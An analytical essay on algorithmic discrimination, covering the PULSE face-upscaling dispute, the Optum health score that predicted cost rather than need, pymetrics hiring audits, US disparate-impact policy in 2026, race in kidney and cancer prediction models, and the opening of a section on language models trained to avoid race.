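Most people judge an act partly by its motive, and a program has none. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, to test whether this makes people more forgiving of discrimination by an algorithm. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a personnel specialist or an algorithm that rated résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The scenario was based on a screening program that Amazon developed and scrapped. Participants rated how prejudiced the motive was and how objective and discriminatory the decisions were.

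Across the studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality. Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to motive, since participants saw less prejudice in an algorithm than in a person. Outrage rose when participants learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had built the algorithm. Expertise made little difference, as even people who said they knew more about artificial intelligence were less outraged by the algorithm in a sample of more than 150 Norwegian technology workers.

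The explanation is less certain than the main result. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. This conflicts with the other project's explanation for the outrage, although Bigman worked on both. Both projects concern sexism, so they don't show how people judge racial discrimination.

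Participants can reasonably feel less anger at a program than at a bigoted recruiter, since the program bears no ill will. Excusing the company is harder to justify, because it chose the program and could have tested it, and a rejected applicant loses the job whether a program or a recruiter made the decision.

### The PULSE dispute

Researchers at Duke University built PULSE, a program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. It searches through faces that an image generator can produce until it finds one that matches the picture when blurred. Many sharp faces look identical once they are blurred, so PULSE can't recover the real one. In June 2020 a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

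Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. The image generator had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun said the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had audited commercial facial analysis programs with Joy Buolamwini, objected that the harms of machine learning don't come only from biased datasets, and that many scholars had already explained why.

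LeCun's causal claim was specific, and anyone could test it by keeping the program and changing the photographs. PULSE's developers also thought the training images were the likely cause, though they allowed for others. LeCun added that bias matters much more in a product than in a research demonstration, and that engineers building products should choose their data more carefully. He later listed other sources of bias, including a model's design and the goal its developers set for it.

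Gebru objected to treating the dataset as a complete explanation. People chose the photographs in it and decided which faces to test the program on before releasing it. Better data also can't settle whether people should build a particular system. If police use face recognition mainly to watch Black neighborhoods, equal accuracy will not help the residents.

The data and the design can also interact. Suppose 70 percent of the training faces that match a blurry picture are white. A program that picks one of the matching faces at random will return a white face 70 percent of the time. If the developers instead tell it to return the most common type of face, it will return a white one every time. The photographs are the same in both cases, and the extra 30 percentage points come from the developers' instruction. (PULSE uses a more complicated search, so these numbers don't describe its actual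 errors.)

LeCun was probably right about the main reason Obama came out white. His explanation would minimize the problem only if people treated "the data" as something nobody was responsible for, or didn't check whether new data would fix the problem. In the next case, more data of the same kind would have changed almost nothing.

### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Many use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in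 the top 3 percent qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm used insurance claims, including diagnoses and medications, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its inputs did not include race. At the median score, the following year's care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A company that checked the score only against actual costs would have found it close to calibrated by race.

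Obermeyer and his coauthors then checked the patients' health. Among patients at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26 percent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and less well controlled diabetes than white patients with the same score.

Both results can be true because the hospital and other providers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $3,000 of care for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A predicted cost of $12,000 then corresponds to four conditions in the white patient and five in the Black patient. The prediction is correct for both, but the Black patient has to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and his coauthors suggest that poor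 patients face obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work schedules, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or have lost those patients' trust.

To estimate the effect on program admission, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

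They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

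The company could fairly say that it had sold an accurate prediction of cost, which is all an insurer needs to budget for next year. But hospitals were using the score to decide who needed help, and its calibration to cost didn't show whether it did so fairly. The mistake was using cost as a measure of need, so the usual explanation of faulty data doesn't fit either. The cost records were largely accurate, and with a million more of them the model would have learned the same pattern more precisely.

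In October 2019, the study prompted New York's insurance and health regulators to write to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, telling the company to stop using the score or show that it did not discriminate. In 2021 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and other colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organizations to write down what they want a score to measure and compare that with what it predicts. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule in 2024 that forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule also requires hospitals and insurers to look for tools that use race or another protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but that search would have missed the cost score because it did not use race.

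### Hiring recommendations, pooled and by job

In a second case, the result also depended on which check was used. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were likely to reject the others without further review.

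Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt an investigation, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled them. They then examined each position separately, because the federal guidelines on employee selection apply to particular jobs. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's recommendation rate failed the four-fifths rule and chance was an unlikely explanation. They also corrected for having tested hundreds of positions, some of which would otherwise have looked unfair by chance.

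| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations there at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for the university, illustrates the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out when pooled. Pooling can also hide a gap that always runs in one direction. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. In nine of them the model recommends 60 from each group, and in the tenth it recommends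 60 white and 30 Black applicants. Overall, it recommends 57 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.95, though the ratio in the tenth job is 0.5. This second pattern may be closer to what happened at pymetrics, since only 0.5 percent of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

The company had tried to remove such gaps from each model before using it, and outside researchers confirmed this for seven models. Passing a test during development evidently did not guarantee the same result with real applicants. New York City, which requires audits of hiring algorithms, may be encouraging the weaker check, since its official example of an audit appears to merge data from several employers.

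These results don't establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't determine whether the games predict performance at work, or whether an equally useful model with a smaller gap existed. Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact, partly because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it.

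They also found that the same people were rejected repeatedly, whatever their race. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 42 percent, only about 3 percent would be rejected all four times. The researchers' calculation, which uses each position's actual rate, also predicts fewer applicants rejected every time than they observed. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, about as many applicants were rejected every time as would be expected from independent decisions.

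*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions this harm, arguing that getting past a screening program does little for applicants who then don't get the job, especially if nobody tells them they passed or interviews them. On that view, the number of people employers eventually hire matters more than the number of applications that reach a human reader. The argument is weaker against the racial gaps, because if a model recommends fewer Black applicants for a job and the employer hires only from those recommended, Black applicants are less likely to get it.

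### The government's case against disparate-impact liability

In the United States, a gap like those at pymetrics can begin a disparate-impact claim, and the employer must then show that its practice is job-related. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this form of liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Two agency documents from 2026 set out the reasoning in detail. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), on the main federal law against discrimination at work. In August, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, voted 2–0 for its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

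The constitutional argument starts from the observation that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others. Defending a requirement is expensive and may fail. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single test-validation study, depending on its type. A cautious employer might find it cheaper to bring the groups' pass rates closer together. Suppose 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants pass a test. If the employer passes ten more Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which is enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the employer has chosen those ten people by race, and if the number of jobs is fixed, ten others lose their places. The government may not discriminate in this way itself, so the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the government may not push employers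 into doing so.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

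This argument concerns what the government may make employers do about unequal results. It would apply even if discrimination were common, so it is not minimization. The FTC comes closer to the frame when it asserts that disparate-impact liability serves no "beneficial societal purpose", on the grounds that courts can already punish intentional discrimination and have long experience in seeing through neutral excuses. Punishing intent may deal with an employer who hides a motive, but it does not help a patient whose score is too low because a company predicted cost. The FTC would answer that a disparity often comes from conditions outside the institution, and that its critics wrongly assume the institution caused it. In the health case, researchers could check this, and they found that the choice of label accounted for much of the disparity.

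The FTC also makes a narrower argument about its own powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair" practices but does not mention discrimination or list protected groups. The agency reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, as a ban on intentional discrimination only, and says it will continue to bring such cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted the same reading in April 2026. Someone could accept these readings of current law and still want Congress to ban lending practices that have unjustified disparate effects.

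### The states' reply

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, responded in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They emphasize that the law forbids only unjustified effects, so a business may keep a rule it needs if no less harmful one is available. They also think that looking at effects helps expose well-disguised intentional discrimination.

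Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) until 2025, makes a similar case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the Justice Department has no evidence that the law forces employers to favor some groups, and that the law protects workers of every race. She describes a trucking company that rejected women, many of whom had already driven trucks successfully, because of a test it could not connect to the job. Dropping the test would have fixed the problem without favoring anyone.

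*Ricci* and the trucking case show that employers who find a gap can either improve the test or adjust the results by race. Neither side provides evidence of how often firms do each, though such evidence would make the dispute easier to settle.

Better tests do not remove the disagreement entirely. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A hospital that predicts illness because illness is a better measure of need should be safe under this rule. The same change might be unlawful if the hospital's stated aim were to admit more Black patients. Yet people often discover that a measure is poor by noticing a racial gap, as Obermeyer and his coauthors did.

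Much of the underlying law remains for now. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Private plaintiffs and state officials can still bring cases.

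### Evidence under an intent-only rule

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep a narrow form of disparate impact as a way to find hidden intent. It would presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, though the Supreme Court struck down requirements of both kinds in *Griggs*. It explains that ruling partly by Duke Power's conduct, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Few companies that buy a hiring model today will leave such clear evidence of intent.

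Statistics would remain admissible under this approach, but they would have to prove something different.

| Evidence | If unjustified effects are unlawful | If only intent is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| A model recommends far fewer Black applicants for one job | The employer must justify the model | It is one clue to the employer's motive |
| Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score | It can show that the score measures need badly | It shows little, because the developers wanted to predict cost |
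| An equally good model has a smaller gap | The company may have to adopt it | It suggests a hidden motive if the company refused to adopt it |
| A manager wrote that he wanted fewer Black employees | It is useful but unnecessary | It may decide the case |

The health study would therefore lose most of its legal value, although researchers could still publish it and companies could still act on it. Knowing about a gap doesn't amount to intending it, because the Supreme Court precedent that the Office of Legal Counsel relies on requires a decision maker to have acted at least partly *because of* the effect on a group.

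An outsider would also find it hard to show that a better model exists. The Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work as well at no greater cost. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether such an alternative existed, even with millions of records and the vendor's cooperation, both of which a rejected applicant normally lacks.

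Some evidence of discrimination may never be collected. *FTC ends disparate-impact discrimination claims, revises dealer compliance obligations* (CBT News, 2026) reports that the FTC changed the obligations of three car businesses that had been subject to statistical disparate-impact requirements. Employers that used pymetrics could decide whether to let it ask applicants about race, and a company that isn't liable for effects has less reason to allow this. Where nobody has recorded race, investigators have sometimes estimated it from surnames and addresses. The FTC objects that this method makes many errors for racial minorities, and that investigators who use it have to infer the disparity before they can infer discrimination. The objection is reasonable, but it also supports recording race directly.

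## Abstract liberalism: leaving race out of the model

A developer who wants a fair model can begin by deleting the race column from the data, so that the model can't use a person's race directly. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, programmers tend to use it to comply with American discrimination law.

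The idea of leaving race out of a model resembles the view of Sue, the student whom Bonilla-Silva criticized for ignoring university applicants' different starting points. Watson-Daniels connects abstract liberalism mainly to the measures from the first section. She thinks researchers often accept equal performance across groups as a reasonable form of equality because it sounds like equal opportunity. Applying the frame to a model's inputs extends her argument, though she also asks whether race-blindness should be the goal.

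### What a model can infer without race

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white. In their town, 80 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants live south of the river, so an applicant from the south has an 80 percent chance of being Black. Suppose also that 80 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants attended one of three schools. If home and school are unrelated within each group, the odds that an applicant who lives in the south and attended one of those schools is Black are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 percent. In real data such facts overlap, so each one adds less information, but a model may use hundreds of them.

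Now suppose that 90 percent of white borrowers and 65 percent of Black borrowers repay, wherever in the town they live. A model whose only input is the address will estimate that 85 percent of northern borrowers repay and 70 percent of southern ones. It will score northerners higher because address is a proxy for race, even though location makes no difference to repayment within either group.

An analyst needs records of race to discover this. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) reports a consensus among researchers that hiding race from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects.

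Removing proxies for race as well would require defining them, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds that neither programmers nor lawyers have an agreed definition. Courts sometimes use the term for a variable so close to race that using it amounts to using race, which raises a concern about disparate treatment. At other times they use it for a variable that is strongly correlated with race and produces unequal results. Courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies, but have declined to recognize discrimination based on certain hairstyles that people strongly associate with race. Intuition does not reliably identify proxies either, since a person's online purchases may reveal more about their race than their ZIP code does.

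Correlation with race alone is too broad a test. Income is correlated with race in the United States, and a lender that ignored it would make loans people couldn't repay. A more useful test is whether a variable still predicts repayment among people of the same race. The address in the example fails this test, while income would probably pass. But a variable can pass because of earlier discrimination. For example, a neighborhood might predict repayment because lenders had refused to invest there.

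To get around the definition, economists have proposed removing the influence of race from every input. One version estimates the model with race included, so that the address doesn't absorb the effect of race, and then makes predictions as if everyone had the same race. In the example, every applicant would get the average, 77.5 percent. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects that race and its proxies don't separate cleanly, because officials have long used ancestry, birthplace and similar facts to decide a person's race. The article also considers judging a model by its results. Someone must then decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, which the article regards as a political decision that calculation can't settle.

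### A test score that means different things

Proxies are a problem when they give a model information about race that its developers wanted to exclude. Excluding race can also cause errors by hiding that the same input can mean different things for different racial groups.

Suppose a university wants to admit applicants by ability but sees only a test score. Coaching raises the score by 10 points without changing ability, and 60 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants were coached. Ability is spread evenly, so about as many applicants have an ability of 60 as of 70. Consider 100 white and 100 Black applicants who all scored 70.

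| Applicants with a score of 70 | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Had coaching (ability 60) | 60 | 20 |
| Had no coaching (ability 70) | 40 | 80 |
| Average ability | 64 | 68 |

A race-blind model gives all 200 applicants the same estimate, 66, which is on average two points too high for the white applicants and two points too low for the Black applicants. A race-aware model estimates 64 for the white applicants and 68 for the Black applicants. Suppose the university has 100 places and chooses at random among applicants with the same estimate. With the race-blind model, it admits about 50 applicants from each group, and their average ability is 66. With the race-aware model, it admits all 100 Black applicants, and their average ability is 68.

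Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, make this argument in general form. They separate the prediction from the decision. They argue that a university that wants a more diverse class may reasonably set different thresholds for different groups, but that this preference should not change how it predicts applicants' performance. Withholding race makes the prediction less accurate. In their empirical example of college admissions, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

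A third option for the invented university is to ask applicants about coaching and fill its 100 places from the 120 who had none. Those admitted would have an average ability of 70, and about two thirds would be Black, without the university using race. The race-aware model used race as a rough substitute for data on coaching, which the university hadn't collected. But applicants might lie about coaching, and developers often don't know which fact is missing.

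The argument also depends on the label, because adding race improves the prediction of whatever the label records, and the health score's label records spending rather than illness. In the earlier hypothetical example, four chronic conditions led to $12,000 of care for a white patient and $9,600 for a Black patient. With equal numbers of both, a race-blind model would predict $10,800 for each. A race-aware model would predict both costs correctly, but it would rank Black patients lower for extra help than the race-blind model would.

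### Removing race from kidney estimates

Doctors usually use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients because Black participants in earlier studies had more creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment rested on a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. That explanation resembles naturalization more than abstract liberalism, and the equation was race-aware.

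The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start earning waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 milliliters per minute. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9 with it and did not qualify. The same happened to any Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was between about 17.3 and 20.

In 2021 researchers published a new equation that omits race. The error for Black patients remained but reversed direction. Compared with direct measurements, the old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6. For everyone else, the overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9, so the difference between the groups' errors more than doubled. Researchers disagree about how much removing race reduces accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy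 of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, contrasts a study by Inker's team, which found modest remaining bias, with one by Hsu's team, which found larger bias and poorer accuracy.

Which error is worse depends on the decision. A low estimate helps a patient who needs a transplant. According to SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients, the national transplant network prohibited race-based equations in July 2022. In January 2023 it began letting hospitals backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. The network's monitoring report, OPTN (2024), finds that Black candidates' chances of joining the list and qualifying for waiting time improved within two years.

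A 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* examined the backdating. It covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1 percent of them Black, and 21,119 had received extra waiting time by June 2025, HealthDay reports. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then leveled off. The policy was not randomly assigned, and transplants became more common overall during the study, but the immediate jump is easier to attribute to the policy than a gradual rise would be.

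Hospitals had to identify their Black patients and obtain old laboratory results to correct the effects of a race-aware equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) found that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one center received extra time, while 104 lacked the required records. Someone who objects to all uses of race could also object to the backdating, since it moves some patients up the list and others down. Its defenders can answer that the old equation had deprived these patients of that time.

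A low estimate of kidney function can harm patients, because doctors may reduce or withhold a drug when a patient's kidneys seem weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early cancer drug trials. Removing the race multiplier raised the number whom dosing rules would exclude from treatment or give an adjusted dose by 61 to 163 percent, depending on the drug. The current 2021 equation probably has a smaller effect, because the simulation used the 2009 equation with the multiplier deleted, which underestimates Black patients' kidney function by about twice as much. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* tested the 2021 equation on 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones and found a minimal effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs.

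Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, may avoid much of this conflict. It replaces a guess based on race with a better measurement, as a question about coaching does. The systematic review reports that race made no difference to the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C, and Inker's and Hsu's teams both recommended it as a promising alternative.

American medicine has continued to move away from race-based equations. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication. In October, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) described adoption of the 2021 equation as uneven. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have dropped race-based tools. Cardiologists have also removed race from their risk equations,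 though Mensah's *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that few researchers have tested how this affects estimates of heart risk outside North America.

### Adding race to cancer predictions

Race adjustment can also lead to more care for Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. The participants, 69.1 percent of them Black, were recruited mainly at community health centers in 12 southeastern states. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer than white participants, but fewer of them reported a relative with the disease (5.9 against 8.4 percent), and more said they didn't know whether they had one (7.2 against 4.4 percent).

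Among white participants, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74. Among Black participants the factor was 0.98, so family history had almost no predictive value. A race-blind model has to use one value for everyone, in this case 1.26. It underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Zink and colleagues built a model that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. In the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1 to 74.4 percent.

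A common measure of how well a model separates people who get cancer from people who don't rose only slightly for Black participants, from 0.608 to 0.611 (0.5 is no better than guessing). But a small gain in accuracy can still change who gets screened.

Zink and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to poorer records of family history. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the completeness of these records varied with race, ethnicity and preferred language. But missing answers alone are unlikely to produce a result this strong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an affected relative and a cancer risk of 3.5 percent, and the other 900 have a risk of 2 percent. If doctors record only half of the 100 histories, the other 50 people are counted with the 900, and the average risk in that group rises to only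 2.08 percent. The ratio between the groups falls from 1.75 to 1.68, but the researchers observed a ratio of 0.98. Incorrect reports of family history, or other differences in what causes cancer in the two groups, must also have contributed.

The race-aware model also estimated 1.38 times higher odds for Black participants with no known family history, which Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including screening and access to care. They compared a model without race to one with both changes, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 74.4 percent came from correcting the records. The race-aware model can still be the better guide to screening even if nobody knows why the odds are higher.

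A second cancer study had more mixed results. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) predicted whether cancer would return in 4,230 patients after surgery in southern California. The researchers treated a predicted risk above 5 percent as high, because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The table gives the results without race, then with it. Net benefit weighs recurrences found against false alarms, as a percentage of the best possible result.

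| Patients | Missed recurrences | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients. Adding it made predicted risks match actual recurrences more closely for Black patients and reduced missed recurrences in all three minority groups. But Black patients had a slightly higher net benefit when the model left race out, because the race-aware model produced many more false alarms among them. Many of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. More elaborate models, including separate ones for each group, ranked patients less accurately, probably because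 there was too little data on the smaller groups.

### The principled case for race-blindness

Using race as a model input can also raise concerns about fairness to individuals. In the coaching example, 40 white applicants had an ability of 70 and no coaching. The race-aware model estimates their ability at 64, below the 68 it estimates for 20 Black applicants who had coaching and an ability of 60. One of the 40 could reasonably complain that the university had penalized him for coaching that other white applicants' parents bought. Khor and colleagues describe a similar worry in medicine about judging an individual's risk by the averages of a racial group.

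A defender of race-aware models can reply that every prediction about a person relies on the averages of some group. The race-blind model gives the same applicant 66, which is also too low, because other people with his score had coaching. But people can retake a test or explain a score, while they can't change their race. Governments and employers have used race to exclude people for centuries, which is another reason to restrict it more than other inputs.

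There is also reason to distrust anyone with the power to classify people by race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* retells the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military. A lower court had found him eligible for citizenship, which was then open only to white people and people of African origin or descent. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that Indians were distinguishable from white people as a matter of common knowledge. The article uses the case to criticize how judges and programmers construct race, but a defender of race-blindness can conclude from it that institutions should classify people by race as little as possible. Classification is still a problem for multiracial applicants, because a race-aware model's estimate for them may depend on which box someone ticked.

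Race-blindness can also protect minorities. In the town divided by a river, a lender that used race would score every Black applicant at 65 percent, including those in the north, who would score 85 percent on address alone. A developer who asks to use race because it helped Black patients get cancer screening would have to explain why lenders shouldn't be allowed to use it too.

The US Supreme Court adopted much of this reasoning in 2023, when it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority held that the programs relied on stereotypes and that, because places are limited, favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. Universities may still consider an applicant's own account of how race affected his or her life. Under this ruling, the invented university could give credit for an essay about growing up without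 access to coaching, but it almost certainly could not use a model that subtracts six points from white applicants' scores and two from Black applicants'.

### Race in the design of a model

Kim argues that using race while designing a model often isn't discrimination. Other legal scholars had tried to defend race-aware algorithms under the Supreme Court's rules for affirmative action. Kim thinks this concedes too much, because those rules apply only after someone has shown that a practice treats people differently by race or classifies them by it. American law permits many race-conscious actions, such as collecting demographic data or recruiting a more diverse pool of applicants.

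Kim notes that developers choose the label, training data, inputs and method, and that several models may predict equally well while ranking individuals differently. Because no single model is the correct one, an applicant who would have done better under an earlier version can't assume a right to that version. In her view, developers who notice a racial gap and respond by collecting better data or redefining the problem remove an unfair obstacle without preferring anyone because of race.

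Kim accepts that some techniques are probably unlawful and considers some uses of race at prediction time a gray area. Training a health score to predict illness instead of cost is legally safer, since the finished model would treat two equally sick patients alike whatever their race. Estimating an applicant's ability partly from race is much riskier. Including race during training and then assigning everyone the same value for it falls in between, because developers use race to build the model but the model doesn't distinguish applicants by it.

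The point that no single model is correct is persuasive when two models are equally good, but the reason for choosing between them still matters. If a company picks one only because it selects more Black applicants, someone who loses a place as a result can still say that race decided the choice. The Justice Department now takes roughly that view of changes made to alter racial balance, as the previous section explained. Kim wrote before both the department's opinion and the 2023 ruling, so her claims about what the law allows are less secure than her description of how developers work.

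### When the label "abstract liberalism" fits

Watson-Daniels distinguishes active color-blindness, in which people deliberately exclude race, from passive color-blindness, in which they disregard it without noticing. She recognizes that active color-blindness poses a problem for her argument because a fair procedure may aim for it. She doesn't settle when a procedure should do so, though she cites Ben Green's argument that attempts at race neutrality in an unequal society lead to unequal outcomes.

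The distinction is useful but insufficient, since a company can delete race deliberately and still learn nothing about what its model does. Whether anyone checked is more important. A lender fits the label if it removes race, announces that its model can't discriminate and never compares approvals or errors by race. It treats applicants as if their inputs meant the same thing, an assumption that can fail, as the address example shows. Another lender might also decide that race should not affect any applicant's score, but only after keeping race in a separate file for testing and looking for proxies and better inputs. That lender has considered the conditions that the frame leaves out.

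By this standard, you can't tell from a model's inputs whether its developers relied on the frame. The university that asks about coaching never uses race, but it accounts for unequal starting points more precisely than the race-aware model does. The researchers who removed race from the kidney equation didn't rely on the frame either, because they compared the new equation's errors for Black patients and everyone else before recommending it. That holds even if Hsu's team is right that the change reduced accuracy too much.

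The hardest case is a university that knows coaching distorts its scores, can't find out who was coached, and still refuses on principle to consider race. Bonilla-Silva would probably call this abstract liberalism, because the policy preserves an advantage whatever the university's motives. But the university has considered the conditions its applicants started from and decided that judging the 40 uncoached white applicants by their race would be a greater wrong than the error in its estimates for Black applicants. A critic would have to dispute that judgment directly.

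## Language models trained to avoid race

A lender can delete the race column from its records, but the developer of a language model can't do the same, because race comes up in what users type and in the text the model learned from. Developers rely instead on alignment training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased answers. A model that has learned not to judge people by race may do well on tests with explicit questions about race. Researchers have begun to check whether this training removes bias or only keeps the tests from detecting it.

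Psychologists had already studied this kind of avoidance in people. *Seeing Race and Seeming Racist?* (Apfelbaum, Sommers and Norton, 2008) describes how many white people avoid talking about race, or even acknowledging racial differences, so as not to appear prejudiced, and calls this strategic colorblindness. In its four experiments, participants worked in pairs. Whether white participants acknowledged race depended heavily on social pressure, and those who worried about seeming biased avoided it most. Avoiding race may not make the impression people hope for. An earlier study, *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), found that white participants who avoided mentioning race also made less eye contact with Black partners and seemed less friendly. This is a correlation, and nervousness could explain both the avoidance and the unfriendliness.

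### Explicit questions and word associations

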